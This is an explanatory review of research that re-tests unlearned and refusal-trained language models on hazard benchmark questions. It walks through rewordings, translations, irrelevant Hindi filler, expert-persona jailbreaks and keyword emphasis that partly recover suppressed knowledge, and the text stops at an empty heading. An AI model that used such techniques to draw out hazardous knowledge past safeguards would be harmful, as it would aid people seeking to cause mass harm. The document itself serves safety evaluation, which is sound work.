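# Re-testing AI models that score low on hazard questions: rewording, translation, open-ended answers and jailbreaks

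## What does a low score on hazard questions show, and why ask them again?

Researchers who want to know whether a language model could help someone cause mass harm often start by giving it many multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, cybersecurity or chemistry. Some models score close to 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give. Often their makers intended the low score. They may have used *unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest, or *refusal training*, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. A low score does not prove that the knowledge is gone. One way to check is a *re-test*, in which researchers ask the same questions in another form without changing the model. They reword the questions, translate them, remove the answer options, or add a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get past the model's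 safeguards.

### The questions

Most of this work relies on one set of questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its 3,668 questions cover biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). Academics and technical consultants wrote them using threat models, which describe stage by stage how an attacker would proceed. Writing them cost more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

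The questions are a proxy because a public list of questions about actual weapons would itself help attackers. The writers instead asked about knowledge that comes before the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. They assumed that a model without this knowledge would also lack the dangerous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues could check this assumption because they had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, got about the same accuracy on those private questions as on the public biology ones, both before and after unlearning. That is reassuring, though it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

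The authors wrote that a model with a low score will "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". They did not take a high score to show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Re-tests check the claim about low scores.

A score near 25% has several possible explanations. The model may lack the knowledge. It may hold *suppressed knowledge*, which it does not show under the standard test but would show under a different one. It may refuse to answer, or write something that no grader can read as A, B, C or D. Or the unlearning may have damaged the model generally, so that it would also fail tests on unrelated subjects such as geography. Li and colleagues noted that an unlearned model might keep hazardous knowledge and refuse to give it. They also wrote that their own method, which alters only three layers of the network,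 "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### How the models came to score low

The most plausible explanation depends partly on what the developers did to the model. The unlearning methods below all train a finished model a little further on text it should forget, usually alongside text it should remember.

Li and colleagues published the method RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) with the benchmark. It changes a model's activations, the internal numbers passed between layers as the model processes text. On hazardous text, training pushes the activations at one fairly early layer towards a fixed random direction and makes them larger, so that later layers can do little with them. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations on ordinary Wikipedia text where they were. The biology text to forget consisted of research papers behind the questions,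 and training did not use the questions themselves. The disruption may depend on text resembling those papers, in which case a question worded differently might not trigger it.

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) has a more definite target. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) compared how probable each next word is when a preface attributes the text to an expert and when it attributes the text to a novice, then trained the model to favour the novice's words. Biology accuracy on Llama-3-70B, a much larger model than Zephyr, fell from 82.4% to 33.7%.

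Gandikota and colleagues also wanted the model to stay fluent, since a model that produces gibberish can fail an exam even if it still has the knowledge. They measured fluency by how well a second model could predict the text, with lower scores meaning more natural text. The original Zephyr-7B scored 6.0, compared with 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU. But RMU scored better than ELM on two versions of Llama-3-8B, so ELM's advantage in fluency does not hold everywhere. Repetitive text also gets a low score, because it is easy to predict.

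Other methods build on *gradient ascent*, which adjusts a model to make each next word of a text less probable, the reverse of ordinary training. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) describes LLMU, a method that applies gradient ascent to unwanted answers, adds training on randomly mismatched answers, and uses normal text to protect the model's other abilities. Yao and colleagues wanted only to stop bad output, so they counted nonsense replies to harmful prompts as success. After about 1,000 training batches of plain gradient ascent, a small model answered harmful prompts with only blank space. In a run they classed as a failure, the model also answered ordinary questions with nonsense.

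Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this outcome "catastrophic collapse" and say it happens because gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength on text that the model can already no longer predict. Their method, NPO, adapts the training that teaches models to prefer good responses to bad ones, but uses only the bad ones. It also weakens the push on a passage as the model becomes less likely to produce it. If p is the probability that the model now gives a passage and r is the probability that the original model gave it, NPO multiplies the push by 2p^β / (p^β + r^β), where β is a tuning constant. With β at 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 when p is a tenth of r.

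SimNPO removes the original model from that formula and penalises a passage's average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Fan, Liu and colleagues argued in *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) that the comparison with r makes NPO push weakly memorised passages far beyond the point of forgetting and do too little about strongly memorised ones. SimNPO may be less stable, however. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), it often carries a model far from its original state and sharply reduces its general usefulness, even when training includes a term meant to preserve that usefulness. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026).

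Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests by showing it which responses people prefer, without trying to remove what it knows. In 2024, Li and colleagues called it the primary safeguard against misuse and gave its weakness against jailbreaks as a reason to want unlearning. According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's web announcement of the first release, existing safeguards teach a model to suppress or refuse, whereas unlearning removes the knowledge altogether. If so, a re-test should recover a great deal of knowledge from a model trained to refuse and next to nothing from one that has unlearned.

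### What the score counts

General damage is the easiest rival explanation to check, because researchers can give the model other exams. The figures below are from Li and colleagues, who applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B for biology and cybersecurity but not for chemistry. MMLU is a broad four-option exam in academic subjects, including virology. MT-Bench is a test of conversation, scored from 1 to 10.

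| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% | 52.4% | 7.33 |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 25.9% | 7.10 |
| After LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 41.4% | 44.7% | 37.4% | 1.00 |

General damage cannot explain the RMU result, because the model scores the same as before on the chemistry questions and loses only one point on MMLU. There is local damage, though, since accuracy on introductory virology, which is not hazardous, fell as well, to chance. The 31.2% on biology is slightly above chance, as pure guessing on 1,273 questions would nearly always score between 22% and 28%. The model therefore retains some knowledge of the subject or some skill at spotting likely options.

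The model in the LLMU row is at the very bottom of the conversation scale but still gets 59.5% of the biology questions right. This is possible because Li and colleagues never asked it to write an answer. They used *letter scoring*, which takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as its answer, even if the model would have written blank space or an apology. Refusals and gibberish therefore do not show up directly in the score, and a reader cannot tell from the score alone that anything is wrong with the model's writing.

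When researchers do let the model write, they also need its *answer rate*, the share of questions to which it gives a readable answer. In an invented example, a model refuses 800 of 1,000 questions, answers the other 200 and gets 120 of those right. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 12%, whereas guessing on all 1,000 would rarely score below 22%. A score far below the 25% expected from guessing is therefore a sign that the model is not answering, and is little evidence of what it knows. This model was right on 60% of the questions it answered, but that rate may not hold for the other 800, because it may have refused a different kind of question.

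The same arithmetic can make a re-test seem to recover knowledge when it has not. Suppose a model has no knowledge of the subject and gives a readable guess on 40% of the questions, so it scores 10%. If a new prompt makes it guess on every question, its score more than doubles to 25%, though it still has no knowledge of the subject.

### Asking the same thing differently

A harmless question shows what a re-test changes. ATP, in the example, is the molecule that carries energy around a cell.

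| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Original | Which organelle produces most of the ATP in an animal cell? A. Ribosome B. Mitochondrion C. Golgi apparatus D. Lysosome |
| Reworded | An animal cell gets most of its ATP from one organelle. Which one is it? A. Ribosome B. Mitochondrion C. Golgi apparatus D. Lysosome |
| Translated | ¿Qué orgánulo produce la mayor parte del ATP en una célula animal? A. Ribosoma B. Mitocondria C. Aparato de Golgi D. Lisosoma |
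| Open-ended | Name the organelle that produces most of the ATP in an animal cell. |

A student who knows about mitochondria and reads Spanish gets all of these right, but the forms are not equally hard. The open-ended version gives no options to recognise or rule out, and the Spanish one also tests the model's Spanish. A jailbreak usually keeps the question the same and changes the text around it.

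The *recovered share* makes it easier to compare re-test results across models that had different scores before unlearning. It is the re-test accuracy minus 25%, divided by the original model's accuracy minus 25%. Suppose a model scored 65% before unlearning, 29% afterwards, and then 41% when the questions were reworded. The recovered share is (41 − 25) / (65 − 25), or 40%. The same formula gives 10% for the standard test after unlearning, so the rewording accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points.

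The recovered share is unreliable when the original model scored low. Zephyr-7B started at 44.0% on cybersecurity, only 19 points above chance, so a two-point fluctuation, which is ordinary on a test of that length, changes the recovered share by about ten points. The measure is also misleading when the new form is harder for every model. If the original model drops from 65% to 50% in Spanish, an unlearned model that scores 50% in Spanish has recovered everything the test could detect, but its recovered share under the formula is less than two thirds. Researchers can only see this if they also test the original model on the changed questions.

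### The Harry Potter tests

Eldan and Russinovich (2023) ran an early and unusually broad set of re-tests in *Who's Harry Potter?*, after trying to make Llama-2-7B, a small chat model, forget the Harry Potter books. They used GPT-4 to list about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books and give each a bland substitute, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. Then they trained the model to continue passages from the books roughly as it would have continued them with the substitutes in place. This took about one hour of computing on a single processor. Asked "Who is Harry Potter?", the new model described a British actor, writer and director. Its scores on common benchmarks hardly changed.

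Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this model for remaining knowledge of the books. For much of the work they used Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, Familiarity. The model continues a passage, and GPT-4 grades the continuation from 0 to 3 by how much knowledge of the books it reveals. A continuation with details unique to the books counts as 1, one that is only typical of their themes counts as 0.2, and anything less counts as 0. The Familiarity score is the average of these values. The altered model scored 0.09, 77% below the original.

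Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian recovered little. Familiarity fell steeply for both models, and the altered one still scored lower. Lynch and colleagues took this as a sign that the forgetting carries over between languages, but they were cautious because the original Llama-2 did so poorly in both languages that there was little to recover. Two jailbreak prompts raised familiarity modestly. One told the model that it was an expert on the books, and the other made an emotional appeal. Putting the opening lines of the first book, or a summary of the series, before the passage also raised it modestly. Some of the rise from the summaries may be copying, since they name Ron, Hermione and Hogwarts, though the researchers tried to leave out the answers themselves.

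The researchers then used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions about the books, and asked them both with two answer options and as short-answer questions. Most of the gap between the models disappeared on the two-option questions, and the altered model did slightly better than the original on the short-answer ones. Although the altered model's Familiarity had fallen by 77%, the trivia questions showed almost no loss of knowledge.

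Lynch and colleagues suspect that the Familiarity score overstates how well this kind of unlearning works. To score high on Familiarity, a model must produce words specific to Harry Potter, which Eldan and Russinovich trained it to avoid. Picking A or B requires no such word. This explains the two-option result well enough, but it can't fully explain the short-answer result, because a short answer about Harry Potter often has to contain a name from the books. Lynch and colleagues also suggest that the unlearning worked on how the model continues stories but may not have changed how it answers questions, which is a different behaviour. That would explain both results.

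The remaining tests were not re-tests in the sense used here, but they support the same conclusion. Lynch and colleagues trained the altered model further on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series, and its Familiarity returned close to the original's starting level. They also trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the models' internal activations. For easy questions, these worked as well on the altered model as on the original. The unlearning did lower Familiarity more than instructing the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. But the altered model also lost Familiarity with related subjects such as English mythology and the making of the films, much as RMU reduced performance on introductory virology along with hazardous biology.

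The Harry Potter result doesn't carry over directly to hazard questions, because that model failed at free writing and passed a quiz, whereas the WMDP models fail the quiz. But the same reason for suspicion applies. Eldan and Russinovich's main evidence of forgetting came from the same kind of task that their training had altered, and the forgetting mostly disappeared when someone tried a different kind. The WMDP scores above likewise come from one format, in English, with one way of counting the answers.

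## Do the answers return when the question is reworded?

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) asked unlearned models hazard questions as poems, as conversations, in plainer words and in eleven other languages, and reported accuracy rises of up to 1,750%. They only changed the prompt and read the reply, which any chatbot user could do. Some knowledge came back, but most of the 1,750% rise reflects the models answering more often.

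### Forty-two ways of asking

Doshi and Stickland applied LLMU and RMU to two small chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For RMU on Zephyr, they used the model that Li and colleagues had published. As a harmless comparison, they also tried to remove knowledge of biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles as the text to forget and testing the result on ten MMLU subjects, such as anatomy and nutrition.

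Doshi and Stickland tried 42 versions of the questions. In 17 of them, they put five solved multiple-choice questions from another subject, such as law or marketing, before the real one. In the other 25, they rewrote the question as a poem or a conversation, swapped technical terms for everyday words, replaced terms with letters defined beforehand, translated everything, or put filler text in English, Hindi or Latin in front. Some versions combined two of these changes. One harmless sample question is about which structures a dentist should see on a panoramic X-ray. Its poem version opens with "Amidst the dental realm, where shadows play" and leaves the four options unchanged. Doshi and Stickland expected everyday words to help because they suspected that unlearned models stop answering when a question contains technical vocabulary.

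The table gives the best re-test for each model on the hazard questions. Doshi and Stickland published accuracy on all questions and on the answered ones, and dividing the first by the second gives the answer rate. The "credited" column counts each unanswered question as 25% right, the average score for a guess.

| Model, method and subject | Original model | Accuracy, standard → best re-test | Answer rate | Credited accuracy | Best change |
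|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 71.0% | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 26.7% → 43.2% | Hindi translation |
| Llama, RMU, biology | 71.0% | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 26.7% → 28.8% | Solved mathematics questions |
| Zephyr, LLMU, biology | 66.3% | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | 36.8% → 31.3% | Bengali translation |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 66.3% | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 30.3% → 31.5% | Hindi translation |
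| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 25.5% → 33.3% | Farsi translation |
| Llama, RMU, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 6.0% → 16.4% | 18% → 60% | 26.5% → 26.4% | Technical terms removed |
| Zephyr, LLMU, cybersecurity | 42.0% | 14.3%, no rise | 22% | 33.7% | None |
| Zephyr, RMU, cybersecurity | 42.0% | 10.6% → 24.1% | 27% → 65% | 28.9% → 32.9% | Solved law questions |

### Where the 1,750% comes from

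The headline figure comes from Llama with LLMU on cybersecurity, where accuracy rose from 1.0% in English to 17.8% in Farsi. The rounded scores give an increase of 1,680%, so the published figure presumably comes from unrounded ones. Both scores are below chance. Of the questions it answered, the model got 51.4% right in English and 46.8% in Farsi. That implies it answered about 2% of the questions in English (roughly 39 out of 1,987) and 38% in Farsi. So the translation made the model answer nearly twenty times as often, and its answers were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

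With unanswered questions credited at 25%, the score rises from 25.5% to 33.3%, compared with 46.6% for the original model. The recovered share is 38%. A gain of eight points on nearly 2,000 questions is too large to be luck, even for the best of 42 versions, so the effect is real, though much smaller than the headline suggests.

The accuracy on answered questions is better evidence that knowledge survived. Random guessing would get about 25% right, but this model got 46.8% of some 750 right, about the same as the original model on the whole test. Doshi and Stickland ran a statistical test on this kind of figure to confirm that the answers were not random. But the model did equally well on the 39 questions it answered in English, so separating wrong answers from missing ones on the standard test would already have given a hint of surviving knowledge. That evidence is weak because the sample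 is small and those questions may have been the easiest for the model.

On biology, the same model and method give a clearer result. Accuracy rose from 3.0% to 37.4% in Hindi, which is too far above 25% to be explained by guessing. The credited figures are 26.7% and 43.2%, a recovered share of 40%. The recovered shares for the two subjects are nearly the same, but the published rises are 1,750% and 1,150%, because a percentage rise depends mostly on how close to zero the model started.

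Most of the other rises shrink or vanish. Llama with RMU on cybersecurity has a published rise of 173% and a credited change of about zero. Zephyr with LLMU on biology gets worse. In Bengali it answered three quarters of the questions instead of one quarter, but its accuracy on the ones it answered fell from 68.9% to 33.3%, perhaps because its Bengali is poor. Doshi and Stickland gave no scores for the original models on the changed questions, so their results don't show how much of the loss comes from the language. For the same reason, the 38% and 40% above may be too low.

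This study provides almost no evidence that rewording a question in English brings hazardous knowledge back. Poems and conversations never produced the best score on the hazard questions. Removing technical terms did so once, but the credited score did not change in that case. Translations produced the best score four times, and solved examples twice.

These models answered so rarely partly because of how Doshi and Stickland chose them. They trained many versions and kept those that scored below 20% on the material to be forgotten but still did reasonably well on MMLU and in conversation. A score that low usually means the model left questions unanswered, so this rule favoured models that rarely answered. Almost any change that made such a model give an answer letter would raise its score.

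The models recovered more on the harmless biology test than on the hazard questions. Putting five solved chemistry questions before the test question raised Llama with LLMU from 11.7% to 39.6%. On the credited measure, it rose from 31.6% to 49.2%, compared with 69.6% for the original model, a recovered share of 54%. Even Llama with RMU, which barely improved on the hazard questions, rose from 28.7% to 40.4% on the credited measure. Knowledge of a whole field may be harder to remove than knowledge of a narrow part of it.

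Doshi and Stickland then trained the unlearned models for 1,000 steps on ordinary web pages, which took about 20 minutes on one processor. This helps in judging the re-tests, though it is not a re-test itself because it changes the model. All eight scores on the hazard questions returned to within two points of the original. Zephyr with RMU went to 65.7% on biology and Llama with RMU to 46.8% on cybersecurity. A short run on general web text is very unlikely to have taught the models expert virology or hacking from nothing. The knowledge must still have been in the models in some form, and the 42 ways of asking had failed to bring out most of it.

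### Irrelevant Hindi text

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) repeated many of these re-tests on the biology questions with eight unlearning methods and three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama-3). It used both the models' written answers and letter scoring, which avoids the problem of missing answers.

The eight methods included RMU and ELM. RR and RepNoise also disrupt a model's activations on hazardous text. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the text to forget with ordinary training on the text to keep. TAR adds training meant to withstand later retraining, RMU+LAT adds training against disturbances inside the network, and PB&J is a projection-based method. The next table shows letter scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after each method, with scores on a 100-question sample of MMLU in the last column.

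| Method | Standard questions | Hindi text first | Best of ten changes | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 58.1% |
| PB&J | 32.3% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| RR | 32.4% | 32.3% | 32.7% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 27.6% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| RMU+LAT | 30.0% | 27.7% | 31.7% | 50.1% |
| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| GradDiff | 27.4% | 24.8% | 28.8% | 45.6% |
| RepNoise | 25.3% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 37.2% |

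Rewording the questions hardly changed the scores of seven of the eight models. The RepNoise result is not very impressive, because that model had also lost much of its general knowledge. Jang and colleagues make the same point about TAR, GradDiff and RMU+LAT. The PB&J and RR results are more impressive, because those models kept their general ability and their scores still stayed low under every rewording.

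ELM is the exception, as its accuracy on Zephyr rose from about 30% to 57.3% when a few paragraphs of Hindi preceded the question. The original model scored 66.5%, so the recovered share is 78%, compared with about 13% on the standard test. The same text raised ELM's accuracy from 28.9% to 47.2% on Mistral and from 34.5% to 59.2% on the base version of Llama-3, which has no chat training.

The Hindi passage is meaningless placeholder text with no biology in it, and the question after it is still in English with its options unchanged. Almost all of the answers must therefore have come from the model rather than the test. This is the clearest evidence of suppressed knowledge in any of these rewording experiments.

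It is less clear why Hindi filler works. Understanding Hindi doesn't seem to matter, because translating the question itself into Hindi left ELM on Zephyr at about 29%. Filler in English or Latin also raised the score, but only to about 40%. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the model splits Hindi into tokens may disturb whatever ELM trained into it, but they leave this for later work. Rewording the question itself did little for ELM on Zephyr, which scored 32.6% when the question was written as a poem and 28.2% when it used simpler vocabulary. Rewording had its largest effect on the base Llama-3 with ELM, which reached 44.4% when the question was written as a conversation.

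Jang and colleagues also trained *probes*, classifiers like those that Lynch and colleagues used on the Harry Potter model, on the activations at each layer. A probe can find an answer that the model computes but does not write. With ELM, the probes, letter scoring and written answers all did well with the Hindi text. Without it, the knowledge was obscured from the probes too. The Hindi text therefore apparently changes whether the model retrieves the answer at all, rather than whether it writes an answer it has already retrieved. Jang and colleagues describe ELM in one passage as suppressing knowledge at the output, but their probe results fit better with a disruption earlier in the network.

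With RMU, the probes found nothing useful at any layer, with or without Hindi. Letter scores on Zephyr stayed between about 26% and 34% in every version. Jang and colleagues interpret this as robust removal. That is hard to reconcile with Doshi and Stickland's result, because both teams tested the same published model, and training it on a little general web text brought its score back to 65.7%. A more cautious reading is that RMU stops the model from using the knowledge to answer these questions, but the weights still hold much of it.

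The RMU results also allow a check on the 25% credit used above. In the standard test, Zephyr with RMU gave a readable answer to 37% of the questions, the same rate as in Doshi and Stickland's study. On the remaining questions, letter scoring gave 25.2%, so the 25% credit did not understate this model's knowledge. Jang and colleagues conclude that answer format explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge. They did not test LLMU, so the check does not cover it. Li and colleagues' own LLMU model did well under letter scoring although it could barely write, so crediting LLMU's missing answers at 25% may considerably understate its knowledge, both before and after the rewording.

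Adding five solved examples was one of Doshi and Stickland's most effective changes, but it did not help when Jang and colleagues tried it on RMU and ELM, even though they used other hazard questions as the examples. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested five unlearning methods with examples drawn from school and college biology, safe questions close to the hazardous topics, or other hazard questions. Accuracy generally stayed low, and only ELM improved as they added examples. Solved examples show a model that it should reply with a single letter, so they probably helped in Doshi and Stickland's study largely because the models answered more often.

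Some newer methods also resist rewording, according to their developers. *NSRU*, a method that edits a small part of the weights, left a model at 27.2% on the cybersecurity questions. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) put the same questions in three framings, including a role-play and a pretend audit, and the highest score was 29.5%. That is a small gain on a subject where original models score only in the forties, but three framings are a limited test.

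### Emphasised keywords

The changes so far were the same for every question. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, fitted the change to the question. They first took questions that the original model answered correctly and removed one token at a time. If *LP* is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the contribution of a token is

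*LP*(answer, given the full question) − *LP*(answer, given the question without that token).

The keywords are the tokens with a large positive contribution. Zhang and colleagues then made a short addition to the question, such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern", and tried different subsets of the keywords. They counted a forgotten answer as recovered if the unlearned model now gave it.

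On average over six unlearning methods, this recovered 54.4% of the forgotten answers to hazardous biology questions, 51.2% of those about BBC news articles and 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books. Guessing helps most on the biology questions, because they have four options and the researchers tried several prompts on each. Three independent guesses would include the right option 58% of the time. The attempts were not independent guesses, so the comparison is rough, but it makes the 54.4% hard to interpret. The 30.7% for Harry Potter may well be the stronger result, because the model had to write those answers itself.

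Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by saying that unlearning makes a model lose track of the keywords. Their data support this for the news questions, where the unlearned models still relied on the right keywords in 69.6% of the cases where they kept the answer and 35.4% of the cases where they had lost it. For the hazard questions the gap is smaller, at 24.3% and 18.0%. The reported recovery is highest on the hazard questions, where the data support the explanation least, and this is another reason to suspect that guessing played a part.

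The method also needs the original model, which supplies the keywords, so an outsider with access only to the unlearned model could not repeat it exactly. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) went further and reached 93% on 100 hazard questions for one unlearning method, but it gave a second model the right answer and let it write up to 4,220 prompts per question.

### Indirect questions and grammar

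A tester can also ask for something that follows from the forgotten fact. A model that no longer names France as Louis Joseph's country of citizenship might still name the continent where he held citizenship. Questions that combine facts in this way are called *multi-hop* questions. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote six kinds of them about people and places in Wikidata and about Harry Potter, so none of the facts were hazardous. For each kind, they measured the share of a model's original accuracy that was lost.

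The results depended heavily on the form of reasoning. One method tested, *task vectors*, trains a copy of the model intensively on the text to forget, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it removed 59.0% of the accuracy on direct questions and 63.5% on simple chains like the one about Louis Joseph. It removed only 27.6% on questions that require inferring that a premise is false because its consequence is false, and only 34.9% on questions answered by elimination.

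No single form of question recovers the answers after every method, though. RMU on the same model showed the opposite pattern, removing only 22.0% of the accuracy on direct questions but 81.3% on elimination questions. One method left the model much better at backward reasoning than before. The measure doesn't correct for guessing, and a question that rules out some of the candidates is easier to guess, so some of the remaining accuracy on elimination questions may come from guessing rather than memory of the fact.

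Qian and colleagues also tried keyword emphasis on their models. For direct questions, it recovered between 0% and 95% of the forgotten answers, depending on the model and the unlearning method, so averages like the 54.4% above can hide a wide spread. Emphasis often recovered a somewhat larger share of answers to multi-hop questions than to direct ones. With plain gradient ascent on Llama-3.1, for example, it recovered 62.5% of the multi-hop answers and 51.9% of the direct ones.

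Smaller grammatical changes also matter, at least for invented facts. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested models that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors through SimNPO. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* reports that the right answer stayed most probable when a question's modal verb (such as "can" or "could") was changed, followed by changes to its subordinate clauses and changes between a question and a command. Modal verb changes had also ranked first before unlearning, when they gave the right answer a higher probability than the competing wording in 77.7% of comparisons, against 67.6% afterwards. Their lead is therefore partly due to wordings that already suited the models.

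Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) used the same invented authors to test *Cascade*, a method that tries to weaken the knowledge a model is meant to forget at several stages inside the model as well as in its output. The researchers asked about these invented authors in five styles, including rewordings and prompts written to extract the answer, and got the answer in only 0.10% of attempts on average. No attempts succeeded against NPO, but its replies overlapped far more with the wording of the right answers than Cascade's did, so a count of exact successes can miss partial recovery. On WMDP cybersecurity questions, Cascade lowered accuracy from 40.4% to 23.6%, but the researchers asked those questions only in their standard form.

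## Do the answers return in another language?

Doshi and Stickland's translated scores are hard to interpret because they did not report how the original models scored in the same languages. In 2025 and 2026, several teams ran cleaner experiments in which they taught a model facts it could not have known before, made it forget them in one language, and asked for them in others. The models could usually still recall some of the facts. When the forgetting did spread to other languages, the models often lost related knowledge too.

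### Why forgetting might stay in English

A multilingual model shares at least some of its stored facts across languages. Researchers often describe its layers as three stages. The early layers process the words and script of the question. The middle layers represent its meaning in a form that is similar across languages, so the English and Spanish versions of the mitochondrion question should produce similar activations there. The last layers put the result into a particular language. If unlearning in English changes the middle layers, the model should lose access to the fact in every language. If unlearning only changes how the model reads English questions or writes English answers, the model may still give the answer when asked in Hindi.

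Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B at two depths to make it forget high-school chemistry but keep history and law. They trained it in English, Spanish and Portuguese, then tested it in those languages and four others. At layer 30, near the output, RMU had no effect, and English chemistry accuracy stayed at 86%. At layer 2, it cut chemistry accuracy to between 0% and 2% in all seven languages, but accuracy on history and law also fell, from 58% to 1% in German and from 62% to 0% in Italian. Chemistry scores so far below chance mean the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers.

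The three researchers report that when they change only a single middle layer, forgetting spreads to as many as 12 languages and general ability stays intact. The three-stage picture predicts this, but the "near-perfect erasure" on multiple-choice questions may again include questions that the model failed to answer.

### A test in 174 languages and scripts

The grammar results of Skow and colleagues come from a much larger study of languages. They translated TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, into 174 combinations of language and script. They then used *fine-tuning*, a short round of further training, to add these facts to three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B), with a separate copy of each model for each of 27 languages. To each of the 81 resulting models, they separately applied three unlearning methods (RMU, SimNPO and GradDiff) to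 remove the facts about 20 of the authors in the language used for fine-tuning. Another 44 unlearned versions of Tiny Aya, fine-tuned in three languages at once, brought the total to 287 unlearned models.

Methods are hard to compare if one runs longer than another, so Skow and colleagues stopped each run at the first check that showed at least 95% of the intended forgetting in the language used for unlearning. They also trained a comparison model for each taught model, on the same data without the 20 authors. A comparison model still gives the right answers some probability because it can guess, for instance when an author's name hints at a possible nationality.

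Their measure, *residual access*, is

*R* = (*p*(unlearned) − *p*(comparison)) / (*p*(taught) − *p*(comparison)),

where *p* is the average probability that a model gives to the right answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Suppose that in Russian the taught model gives the right answers a probability of 0.40, the comparison model 0.10 and the unlearned model 0.28. Then *R* is 0.18 / 0.30, so 60% of the access remains and unlearning has removed 40%. The formula has the same form as the recovered share, with the comparison model's score in place of the 25% for guessing. Removal can exceed 100% if the unlearned model finds the right answer less probable than a model that never learned it.

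| Method | Removed in the language of unlearning | Removed when only the question is in another language | Removed when question and answer are in another language | Access left in the worst language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% | 18.0% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% | 71.1% |

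RMU scored perfectly on the standard test, but when both question and answer were translated into another language, more than a third of the access remained on average, and three quarters remained in the worst language. GradDiff looks best, with average removal of 110.5%, but a figure above 100% means that it often pushed the right answers below the level of a model that had never seen them. Those cases raise the average and hide the languages where removal was incomplete. In 29% of the other languages, GradDiff removed less than 90% of the access.

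The percentages make the leaks look larger than they are. Teaching a fact in one language raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when the question and answer both were. A language could count as a model's worst even if the taught model's probability there was only 0.05 higher than the comparison model's, so a 75% leak could amount to less than four percentage points. A leak that small is evidence that some of the fact remains, but the model might rarely write it out.

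The result was starker for written answers from models that had learned the facts in six languages. After unlearning with SimNPO in English alone, these models gave the complete answer in 55.3% of cases across the six languages. Unlearning in all six lowered this to 13.7% but raised the share of gibberish replies from 3.1% to 16.9%. English was usually the best single language for unlearning, coming first in eight of nine model and language combinations. In those eight, however, 64% to 77% of the access remained in the other five languages.

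RMU worked worst in Russian for 27 of 70 models, in English for 10 (which had learned and forgotten the facts in another language) and in Arabic for 6. With SimNPO, no language was the worst for more than five models. Testing only languages with little training data would have missed RMU's most common failure, which was in Russian.

Skow and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the script. People write Hindi in Latin letters as well as in its own script, Devanagari. The researchers made models forget facts using questions in Latin letters, with the answers always in Devanagari. One question was about the genre an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, mainly writes in. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

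The effect also appeared when the scripts were swapped. Over 16 runs with two model families, the right answer's log-probability fell further when the test used the same script as the unlearning than when it used the other script. The extra drop was 6.05 units for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU, and a drop of six units makes an answer about 400 times less likely. This is some of the best evidence of suppressed knowledge from any re-test, because the language and the expected answer stayed the same and the question gave no new information.

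### When forgetting does spread

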